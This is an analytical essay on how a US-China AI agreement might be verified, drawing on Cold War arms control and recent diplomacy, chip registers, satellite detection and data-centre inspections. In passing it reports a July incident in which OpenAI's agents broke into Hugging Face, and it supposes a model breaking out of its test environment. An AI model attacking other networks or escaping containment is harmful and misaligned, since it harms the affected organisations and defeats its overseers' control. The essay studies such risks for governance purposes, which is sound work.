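The two governments paused New START inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. Russia refused new inspections in August 2022 and suspended its part in the treaty in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. It also stopped sending data about its forces, and the United States then did the same. Each side had to rely on its own satellites and intelligence. American officials concluded that Russia had not greatly exceeded the treaty's limits, although it might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during 2024. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that they based this judgement on national technical means, not inspections.

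New START, which set the last legal limits on American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. President Putin had offered to keep to its main limits for another year, without verification. Trump called this a good idea, but his government never formally replied. Russia said it would observe the limits for as long as the United States did (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). No treaty now gives either country the right to inspect the other's nuclear forces. The Federation of American Scientists considers it implausible that American, Russian or Chinese inspectors will visit each other's territory any time soon.

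On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Daryl Kimball, the association's director, points out in its *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that the three countries, with Britain and France, have held a formal nuclear dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on arms control.

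Two days after the meeting, the arms control specialist Jeffrey Lewis (2026) proposed in *The 700 Club* that each of the three countries pledge to deploy no more than 700 long-range missiles and heavy bombers. All three are already below that number, so none would have to cut anything. Lewis chose to limit launchers because verifying warheads would take inspections beyond anything China has ever accepted. Satellites could count the launchers, the same method used in 1972.

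### Parity, fear and cheap detection

People who study these treaties often suggest that rivals limit their weapons only when their forces are roughly equal, when a crisis has frightened them, or when each can easily detect cheating.

| Agreement | Means of checking | Relations at the time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test moratorium, 1958 | None agreed | Tense, with talks starting | Lasted nearly three years; ended during the Berlin crisis |
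| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Air sampling and sensors outside the other's territory | Easing after Cuba | Open-air tests by the signatories stopped; underground tests went on |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | None | Détente | Soviet Union broke it on a large scale |
| SALT I and ABM Treaty, 1972 | Satellites and a complaints commission | Détente, despite Vietnam | Launcher limits largely held; Krasnoyarsk radar broke the ABM Treaty |
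| INF Treaty, 1987 | Data, satellites and inspectors | Improving quickly | 2,692 missiles destroyed; United States left in 2019 |
| New START, 2010 | Data, satellites and inspectors | Recovering after the 2008 war in Georgia | Inspections stopped in 2020; treaty expired in 2026 |

Parity mattered most when a treaty fixed the size of forces. In 1964 President Johnson proposed a freeze on long-range missiles, and the Soviet Union, which was far behind, refused. By 1972 it had caught up in launchers and accepted a freeze. New START set equal limits for two arsenals of similar size. But in 1963 the United States had at least six times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, and the two still agreed to the test ban, which did not require either to give up weapons. Under the INF Treaty, the side with more missiles destroyed more of them.

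China's position today resembles the Soviet one of 1964. China has more than 600 warheads, while Lewis puts the American stockpile at about 3,700 and the Russian one at about 4,600. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) notes that its smaller arsenal gives China less reason to accept limits. Whichever country was behind in AI would probably object for the same reason to an agreement that froze capabilities at their present level, but it might accept one that required both countries to run the same safety tests.

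Frightening crises sometimes helped arms control and sometimes set it back. The Cuban missile crisis led directly to the hotline and helped to produce the test ban, but even then Khrushchev would not accept the inspections that a complete ban needed. The shooting down of the U-2 wrecked a summit at which the leaders might have agreed on a wider test ban, and the Berlin crisis helped to end the testing moratorium. American missiles and a NATO exercise badly alarmed Soviet leaders in 1983, but they first responded by walking out of the missile talks, and the INF Treaty came four years later under a different leader. SALT I and New START followed no comparable scare. A crisis seems to help when it frightens both governments about the same danger and leaves them time to negotiate afterwards.

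Ease of detection is the explanation that fits the cases best, but it was not enough by itself, since Moscow rejected an easily monitored test ban for years before 1963. It was not always necessary either, since the two governments accepted expensive and intrusive checks on intermediate-range missiles because both wanted the missiles gone. The most useful comparison is between the two treaties of spring 1972, which the same governments signed within weeks of each other. The Soviet Union largely kept to limits on silos, which satellites could count, but broke a ban on work hidden from them inside laboratories. The weapons also differed in military value, so detection may not be the whole explanation.

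The cases partly support both sides of the debate over whether hostile governments accept checks before their relations improve. The Soviet Union tolerated observation from outside its borders while it still regarded the United States as its main enemy. But it let American inspectors into its missile bases only after Gorbachev had changed its policy, more than thirty years after Eisenhower first proposed inspections.

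The missile inspectors were American and Soviet officials, so neither government had to rely on a neutral agency's findings. The best precedent for an agency that inspects both rivals is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, created after the Cold War by the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. Wasil and colleagues describe it as modelled on the IAEA. Its international inspectors verified the destruction of the declared American and Russian stockpiles, which Russia completed in 2017 and the United States in 2023. By the time the two governments agreed to this, they had inspected each other's missiles for several years and had already decided they no longer wanted the chemical weapons.

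## What the United States and China have agreed on AI so far

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. They had not accepted any limits on their AI programmes or any checks on each other. They had made most of these agreements in the previous seven months, during which each government also moved to keep more of its AI technology from other countries.

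### Talks under Biden

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold official talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. The two delegations met only once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Singer blames the thin results on a mismatch between the two teams, starting with who led them. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American team, which included senior officials who worked on AI safety and critical technologies. China's Foreign Ministry led the Chinese team, with support from the science and industry ministries, the economic planners and the internet regulator. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that Chinese officials saw the talks mainly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as they had used talks on climate, while the Americans wanted a specialised channel for managing risk. A government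 that wants to steady relations can count the meeting itself as a success, but the Americans needed answers to technical questions.

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. It still seems to be the only rule about the use of AI that both have published in the same words. It was easy to accept, since neither had shown any wish to let a machine launch its missiles. Neither can check whether the other is following it. They also did not define "control", so giving an officer one minute to approve a computer's recommendation would arguably satisfy the rule.

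### Three summits in 2026

Official contact on AI resumed after Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that the two presidents had agreed on a dialogue about AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the United States at first issued no similar statement and that the Chinese one gave no date for the dialogue. Trump's remarks on the flight home suggested that the leaders had discussed little about AI beyond shared safety standards. His trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said they had not discussed chip export controls.

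*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials argued for the talks in July on the grounds that discussing AI safety would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. This argument requires no goodwill, so it is a good way to persuade a suspicious government to attend. But Chinese officials can read it too, and it gives them a reason to send people who say very little.

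Asia Times (2026) reports that some commentators in Chinese state media thought the Trump administration wanted talks because it feared losing the AI race, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a Shanghai conference on 17 July. They expected Washington to tighten its restrictions on Chinese AI anyway, which it did in November.

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, met in New York on 20 September to prepare for Xi's visit. Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026) reports that Bessent called the talks successful. Four days later, China's commerce ministry described the talks as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

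The talks on AI have moved from the diplomats and security officials who handled them in 2024 to the officials who negotiate tariffs. Bessent and He have the confidence of their presidents, and their teams know each other well, since the September meeting was part of the eighth round of trade consultations. But a quarrel over trade could now interrupt the talks on AI. The current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

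Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and the American and Chinese lists of results both announce a dialogue on AI to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The American list is in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese list is in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), where AI is the seventh of eight items. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two passages on AI together, and they are nearly identical.

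The small differences between the two texts show that each government wrote its own. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's new name for AI of every kind. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also said the two sides had agreed to use this term, but the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. The White House promised the next exchange "by November", and Beijing "in November". Neither government has published a signed agreement.

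Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) found no major breakthrough in the results. It quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw the plans for working-level contact and crisis management as an effort to make the new stability more durable. Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

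In New York on 10 November, Bessent gave the fullest public account of the dialogue's purpose. He said it was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also told his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

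Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. According to Xinhua's account, reproduced in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi called for closer communication on AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control. Trump named super intelligence as an area for more cooperation, along with farm products and energy. In that account, neither man announced an agreement on AI.

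The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two other versions from the same interview. In one, AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and in the other, no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. The first version is much broader than these two, because it would cover a drone picking its own target, and few generals would call a single drone strike a major operation. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word used in 2024.

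Xi's remark about human control fits all three versions, so Bessent may have been describing a real understanding, but the Chinese account of the meeting does not mention one. Trump and Xi did publish a declaration on nuclear risks with Vladimir Putin that day, which Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026) describe as symbolic in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*.

By the end of November, there seemed to be no public report of a separate meeting for the AI dialogue's November session. The two governments may count the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as that session, since Bessent had said beforehand that the conversation would advance the dialogue. Trump and Xi expect to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they would probably also have to decide what happens to the trade truce.

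### What is in writing and what is missing

| Subject | Who has published it | What is still open |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear use (November 2024) | Both governments | What counts as control; any means of checking |
| Regular AI dialogue (September 2026) | Both | Agenda, membership, date of the next session |
| Incident channel (September 2026) | Both | Who staffs it, what triggers an alert, what follows one |
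| Memorandum on military crisis communication (September 2026) | China's list promises it "as soon as possible" | The text itself; whether it covers AI |
| Exchange of testing methods (November 2026) | United States only, as an expectation | Which methods, and who would take part |
| Humans in military decisions (November 2026) | United States only, in an interview | Whether it covers all decisions or only major operations |

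The incident channel is the most practical item on the list but also the least finished. Berkowitz pointed out in September that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would have to tell the other. Bessent has since said that each government should be able to alert the other quickly if one of its own models is involved in a serious incident. But as late as 17 November, EconoTimes could find no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (*U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

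The July break-in at Hugging Face shows why these gaps matter. OpenAI's agents attacked another Western company, so American officials could reasonably have treated it as no business of China's. If the agents had instead entered a hospital network in Shanghai, Chinese officials would have seen an attack from American systems, and a quick call from Washington could have prevented a dangerous guess about who was behind it. But the American government would first have had to learn of the accident from OpenAI. Neither government's text mentions companies, although they would usually be the first to know of an accident.

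An alert can also reveal what a model is capable of. If American officials warned Beijing that a new model had broken out of its test environment, they would be disclosing that it had the ability to do so. The more impressive the escape, the more a government would want to keep it quiet, at least until it was sure no one abroad had noticed. A narrow duty to report could help, with the two sides agreeing to warn each other only when an AI system has reached, or is about to reach, networks in the other's territory. Each would then be disclosing something the other was likely to discover anyway.

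### Chips, copying and export controls

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips. The new measures covered chips in data centres outside China where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Earlier controls had focused on where the chips went, so a company that could not import a chip could often still use one in another country. Bessent said that remote access "has been curtailed".

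Nvidia's H200 remained the most advanced American AI chip that companies in China could buy under licence. Bessent called this a "very firm line" by Trump. He also said that China had ordered few because it was trying to build its own chips, and that it was probably many years behind. If he is right about the orders, the United States has less to offer in a trade of chips for safety promises than it might seem. Chinese officials may prefer weaker domestic chips to a supply that an American president can cut off.

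Accusations of theft have made things worse. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, alleged in a memo shortly before the May visit that Chinese organisations were running "industrial-scale" operations to take American companies' most advanced AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). Much of the complaint concerns distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers to a very large number of questions. In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

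This dispute could directly hinder an agency. Like someone trying to copy a model, an evaluator from another country would ask it thousands of questions and keep the answers, so an American company might find it hard to tell a thorough safety test from an attempt at copying.

In November 2023 the United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration, which called for international cooperation on the risks of frontier AI. Later that month Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024 but announced no joint commitments. In November 2024 the two leaders affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. None of these agreements included a way to verify compliance.

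China has begun to build its own export controls. On 16 October the commerce ministry proposed restrictions on 23 AI technologies, including those for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that a company would need permission to deploy a restricted model abroad, but could still serve foreign customers through a website or an app. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get easier licensing. The ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. Until the list is final, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

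The draft could also affect international testing. If a Chinese developer had to install a restricted model on an agency's computers in Geneva or Singapore, the developer might need an export licence, and the ministry could then decide which models foreigners examined. However, the two governments could write an exception for an agency they had both joined.

Xiao had recommended in September that neither government impose new sanctions just before a round of talks. The United States did something close to imposing them in November, and the summit went ahead anyway. This is some evidence that the two governments can keep their disputes over chips separate from a leaders' meeting. It is less clear that they can do the same for talks between technical experts, who would be discussing the very models that the controls are supposed to slow down or protect.

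### What each government wants from a global body

Kratsios told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that the United States rejected any new global governance structure for AI, which was already settled policy. A year earlier, he had told the Council that Washington would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the UN's scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to two. The United States voted against, although the panel has no power over anyone.

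The United States objects to a body above governments, which does not rule out agreements with other governments, such as the incident channel. It might also accept a network of national testing institutes, like the one Chris Lehane of OpenAI proposed in May, especially with an American institute at its centre. It would have to change its policy to accept an agency whose staff could enter an American laboratory and report to an international board, and that would probably require a different president.

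Chinese leaders have been friendlier to the idea, at least in official statements. In October 2023 China's Global AI Governance Initiative supported discussions within the United Nations on "an international institution to govern AI". Chinese diplomats like the UN partly because most developing countries have a vote there and China has a veto in the Security Council. China's own World AI Cooperation Organization is mainly about sharing technology, training people and coordinating rules. Neither plan commits China to letting foreign inspectors into its data centres, and no Chinese official seems to have offered that.

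China's support for a global institution may be sincere, but it is untested, because Beijing risks little by offering it while Washington blocks the idea. If an American president changed course, Chinese officials would have to say what access they were prepared to give, and to whom.

The two countries have been able to cooperate on AI in the UN when the subject was vague. In 2024 each co-sponsored the other's nonbinding General Assembly resolution on AI. The American resolution was about safe and trustworthy systems, and the Chinese one was about help for developing countries.

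Britain plans to seek global AI standards through its G20 presidency in 2027, which would give the United States and China a third place to negotiate. Both already belong to the G20, so neither would have to join a group led by the other. But the G20 has no permanent staff, works by consensus, and can't force members to carry out its decisions. The United States also boycotted the 2025 summit in Johannesburg. British officials could perhaps get both countries to endorse common terms for tests and incidents, but an inspection system would need a treaty and an organisation to run it.

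The IAEA's inspectors became useful once the superpowers shared a worry about other countries. Washington and Beijing may be starting to share a similar worry about AI. The Chinese export draft is partly aimed at misuse, and Bessent complains of "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks. But he blames the Chinese models themselves and cites the danger as a reason for American laboratories to stay ahead. So far the two governments have not publicly named any group or country that they would work together to keep from getting powerful AI.

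### Has diplomacy reached the hotline stage?

The incident channel, like the hotline of 1963, is meant to stop an accident or a misunderstanding from starting a conflict. It requires as little trust as the hotline did, because two governments that suspect each other of espionage can still want a reliable way to reach each other.

American and Soviet negotiators had agreed on the circuits, routes and terminals for their hotline, and it was working about ten weeks after they signed. By contrast, about ten weeks after the Washington summit, the American and Chinese governments had not yet said publicly which offices the AI channel would connect. The AI channel also has a harder job, because leaders could use the hotline for any emergency, while officials need to know what an "AI incident" is before they can be expected to report one. In that respect, the channel is closer to a 1971 American-Soviet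 agreement under which each side promised to notify the other immediately of an accident that might set off a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war.

Recent experience with other communication channels between the two countries is discouraging. China suspended several military channels in August 2022 in protest at Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. After American aircraft shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, Beijing declined the Pentagon's request for a call between the defence ministers. Soviet leaders used the hotline in crises, but Chinese leaders have sometimes stayed silent to show displeasure, which would make an AI channel least reliable when relations were bad. The military memorandum promised in September might help, if the two sides conclude it and agree in it on what happens when one of them is angry.

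The other steps of 2026 have different Cold War counterparts. An exchange of testing methods would resemble the 1958 meeting of scientists in Geneva, which at least gave diplomats a common set of technical questions to argue about. The reported understanding on military decisions is more like the Biological Weapons Convention, since neither side could check whether the other was complying. A commander would lose less by keeping a human in the decision than the Soviet Union thought it would lose by giving up germ weapons, though that could change if machines fought much faster than people can follow.

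Washington and Moscow also set up the hotline late in a negotiation. By then they had spent almost five years negotiating a test ban and had argued about the exact number of inspections, and they signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty less than seven weeks later. American and Chinese officials have held no such negotiation on AI, and they have no draft limit to take up if relations improve. Trump and Xi could stay on good terms for another two years without producing one, unless they tell officials to start drafting it.

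## What an AI agency could count and inspect

If American and Chinese officials draft a limit on AI, they will have to write it in units that somebody can check. Nuclear inspectors have had such units for decades. The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of nuclear material from which a state might be able to make an explosive device, allowing for unavoidable losses in manufacture. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

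The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into the metal parts of a bomb if everything else were ready. Plutonium metal would take 7 to 10 days, used reactor fuel one to three months, and low-enriched uranium three to twelve months. The shorter the time, the more often inspectors have to visit to catch a sudden removal. They also want to establish that nobody has removed a significant quantity from each plant over the whole accounting period, perhaps a little at a time.

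These figures come from physics and chemistry, so better software does not change them. An AI agency would also need to define an amount that matters and a deadline for detecting its misuse, but in AI both change over time.

### The case for counting compute

Trained models, data and algorithms would be poor units for an agency to count, because anyone who has them can copy them, which is not true of chips. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, adds that large training runs need buildings and a great deal of electricity, that governments can control who gets the chips, and that computing operations are easy to add up.

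The chip supply is also concentrated in a few companies, which is why Belfield's scheme relies on it. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), ASML of the Netherlands makes all the machines that print the finest circuits, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors. Inspectors at a few dozen factories could count most of the world's new AI chips before anyone switched them on.

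*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) favors a limit on compute over one based on tests of the models. Testers can find only the dangers they think to look for, and they need a model to test, whereas a compute limit takes effect before the model exists.

Compute is only a rough guide to danger, and nobody can derive the right limit from first principles. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals that would ban training runs above a fixed size. One sets the limit at 10^24 operations, another at 10^25 and the other two at 10^27, so the loosest limit is a thousand times the strictest. Nuclear experts do not disagree nearly this much about how much plutonium a bomb takes.

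### A training run measured in chips

Take a training run of 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in Belfield's scheme. Suppose each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, a plausible rate for Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip that went on sale in 2022. The run then needs:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days

A developer could do this with about 32,000 chips in 90 days or about 8,000 chips in a year. The closest equivalent to a kilogram of plutonium is therefore a chip-day, and an agency would have to know how long the chips had been running as well as how many there were. At roughly one kilowatt per chip, the 90-day run would draw about 32 megawatts.

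Researchers keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. If it falls threefold each year, a model that takes 32,000 chips 90 days to train today will need about 10,700 chips for the same period next year, 3,600 in two years and 1,200 in three. A developer who kept all 32,000 chips could finish in 30 days next year, 10 days the year after and just over three days the year after that. Under the IAEA's monthly reporting schedule, a ten-day run could end before the agency learned of it.

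A threefold yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed level of performance is close to the best-measured rate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) collects the published measurements. In one study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed for pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, halved every 8.4 months, which is a 2.7-fold fall each year. The compute needed to run a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen about 3.2-fold a year, after allowing for better hardware.

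More recent estimates that try to cover all of training are higher and much less certain. *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress*, published in February 2026 by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. This estimate includes the later stages of training, which produce the current "reasoning" models, and improvements in data as well as in algorithms.

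The highest figure comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants governments to be able to halt frontier development. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at the model trained with the least compute so far to reach each level of ability. Its weighted average is about sixtyfold a year, though the median is sixteenfold. An agency should worry about this kind of catching up, since a violator would often be repeating what a leading company had already done. But the method fits lines to a handful of models, and Epoch AI warns that such lines can give absurdly fast results.

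| Yearly fall in compute needed | Basis | Chips for a 90-day run after one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | Low end of Epoch AI's range | 16,000 | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| Threefold | Close to the measured rate for pretraining | 10,700 | 3,600 | 1,200 |
| Tenfold | Epoch AI's best guess | 3,200 | 320 | 32 |
| Sixtyfold | MIRI's weighted average | 540 | 9 | Fewer than one |

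The bottom rows probably exaggerate what a small hidden project could do. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 per cent of the efficiency gains it measures, on a logarithmic scale, to changes that help more as training runs get bigger. If that is right, a project confined to a small cluster would gain much less from those changes. The evidence is thin, because the experiments used at most 10^18 operations and the researchers extrapolated from there to 10^23.

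Hardware also improves, by about 1.5 times a year according to *From AGI to ASI* (2026). To the extent that this means faster chips, the numbers in the table would fall even more quickly.

The largest training runs, meanwhile, have probably passed 10^26 operations already, and their compute has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A run of 5 × 10^26 operations would take about 160,000 of the same chips for 90 days, and that many chips in one place would be very hard to hide. Watching only the leading developers would therefore be a fairly manageable job for an agency. Keeping everyone below a fixed level of danger would be much harder, because each year more people could reach that level with equipment that inspectors would be less likely to notice.

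In either case the agency would have to keep revising its significant quantity. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that experts lower the limit whenever a model matches an earlier one's test scores with less compute. Washington and Beijing would have to let someone make these changes without renegotiating the treaty each time, and neither would like to leave that to a committee it could not block.

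### How much warning is enough

The IAEA's deadlines depend on how long it takes to make a bomb. The equivalent for an AI agreement might be how long a rival would need to gain a decisive lead after it started to cheat. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) works this out for two imaginary countries that agree to pause frontier development while one is six months ahead. If the trailing country alone secretly resumed work at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up. If it waited two years before resuming, it would need only 5.74 months, because both countries would have kept installing chips and it would have far more to use.

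If the trailing country had as many chips as the leader from the start, it would catch up in 4.4 months. The other government would have to discover the breach, believe the evidence and respond within that time. In Gan's main example, monitoring good enough to deter cheating becomes more expensive than the agreement is worth after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months.

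Gan took several of the inputs from a published scenario and assumed others, including that compute doubles every six months, so the exact dates are too uncertain to plan inspections around. The more reliable conclusion is that a pause gets harder to police each year if data centres keep growing, even if everyone complies. A treaty could slow this by limiting new chips as well as training runs, but governments would have to give up far more, since they also want chips for hospitals, banks and ordinary software.

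### A register of chips and data centres

Nuclear safeguards begin with a declaration, and so do most plans for AI. Christina Krawec, who has worked on nuclear safeguards, went through 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states and looked for an AI equivalent of each. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, considers whether each tool is technically possible, whether it needs cooperation between governments, who would want it and how soon it could start. She discusses three of the tools in detail, chosen to show different levels of promise:

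- A database of public information has high feasibility. The IAEA's version collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day, and analysts check the entries by hand. Independent researchers could build one for AI without anyone's permission.
- Voluntary reporting has medium feasibility. States tell the IAEA about some trade and research that they have no duty to declare. AI companies already publish reports on their models and could add summaries of the compute they used or the outside audits they took part in.
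- A full hardware inventory for each data centre, the counterpart of the IAEA's lists of nuclear material, has low feasibility.

Krawec rates the inventory low because no international body has the power to demand it. That is a reason to doubt that it will happen soon, but hardly a reason not to create an agency, since the agency would be that body. The technical side is much easier. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) rate a register of chips, their owners and their locations as highly feasible, and think governments could have one within a year.

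New chips are relatively easy to track because fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and follow it to a declared data centre. They would have to do this in China as well as in Taiwan, because Chinese companies are building their own chips and a register that covered only imports would miss those chips.

Chips already sold are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide. Epoch could trace 15.7 million of these to the company that owns them. It attributes 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China in general and the rest to small companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could identify many of these owners but would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for. If those chips matched the ones in the worked example, they could carry out about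 thirty runs of the example's size at once. They are surely scattered among many owners, most of them doing nothing sinister, but an agency could not confirm that from its register.

Chips are hard to trace because, while some customers buy from Nvidia or a server maker, others buy through a chain of distributors and small resellers around the world. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) also expects some governments to stockpile chips before a treaty takes effect, or to refuse to declare those in military data centres. The Pentagon and the Chinese army seem unlikely to be more open about computers than about nuclear sites.

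A good register of new chips would keep the number of unaccounted-for chips from growing. If all new chips went to monitored sites, the agency would only need to search for hidden chips made before the treaty. Those chips would wear out and gradually matter less if algorithms didn't improve, but at the measured rate of progress, the same million chips could do three times as many equivalent runs each year as the year before.

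### Looking from outside

Satellites can find large data centres as well as count missile silos. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellite images reliably reveal sites above about 10 megawatts, which is enough power for some 10,000 H100 chips. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so a site of this size needs cooling equipment that looks unusually large for the building. An automatic classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in one set of satellite images and missed all the smaller ones. The cooling equipment at a site with 1,000 chips can resemble that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

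Electricity records become less useful below about the same size. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325 worldwide, most of them doing ordinary computing. Investigators could look into each one. The same estimate gives 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above a tenth of a megawatt, and millions of ordinary businesses also use that much power.

The 32-megawatt run in the worked example is easily visible to satellites today. If the compute it needs falls threefold a year, a 90-day run will shrink to the limit of what satellites can detect in about 13 months. At Epoch AI's tenfold rate, this would take six months. Belfield is therefore right that chips and power supplies reveal frontier training, but only at its present size, and governments could lose this way of detecting it before they finish negotiating how to use it.

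Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their 10-megawatt figure depends on a single public analysis. Intelligence agencies may do better with unpublished images and sources, but a government that tried to hide a site could probably conceal larger ones from the public methods. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. A project of that size also needs engineers, builders and suppliers, any of whom might reveal it.

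### Inspectors in the building

An on-site inspection of a declared data centre would resemble the IAEA's yearly count at a power reactor. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how such an inspection could work under American export controls. Before the visit, the owner sends the inspectors an inventory, a plan of the racks and shipping records. The inspectors then check the serial numbers of a random sample of chips and compare the site's records with what the exporter reported.

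Avellar and Grunewald rate this method as established and highly effective, but expensive and intrusive. Video tours cost less, with the inspector telling staff where to point the camera, but a dishonest operator could stage them or use AI to fake the footage. A newer idea is to ask an owner at short notice to send back a few randomly chosen chips, which would be hard if the owner no longer had them.

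Inspectors can also be deceived during physical visits. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men connected with Super Micro, an American server maker, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme used non-working copies of servers, with labels and serial numbers, in place of machines that had already left. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors verify who is showing them round and test that the machines work. Nuclear inspectors are familiar with this kind of trick, since the IAEA's glossary mentions dummy fuel assemblies as a way to hide a theft.

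Between visits, an agency could use seals and cameras, as the IAEA does, or have the chips report where they are. A chip can exchange signals with trusted servers at known locations. Since signals cannot travel faster than light, a quick enough reply proves that the chip is within a certain distance of the server. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that a secure version was at least two years away, because a government might extract the secret key that identifies a chip and use it elsewhere. Avellar and Grunewald now think that exporters could start using the method within about a year. But they mainly aim to stop smugglers, and the same method may not stop a government with its own chip laboratories.

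The cost of these checks depends on how small a data centre the agency has to inspect. Baker estimated in 2023 that inspecting chip accounts would cost about as much as nuclear inspections, or less, if the rules applied only to very large AI projects in data centres. A staff the size of the IAEA's inspectorate could visit a thousand large data centres every year, but not 30,000.

### Finding out what the chips were doing

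Dodge and Hochberg point out that a count of chips does not reveal their use, which is a fair objection to an agency that only counts hardware. Scher and Thiergart's answer is to account for chip time. The operator logs what the chips did, inspectors verify parts of the log, and the operator then shows that too little time remains unexplained for a forbidden training run.

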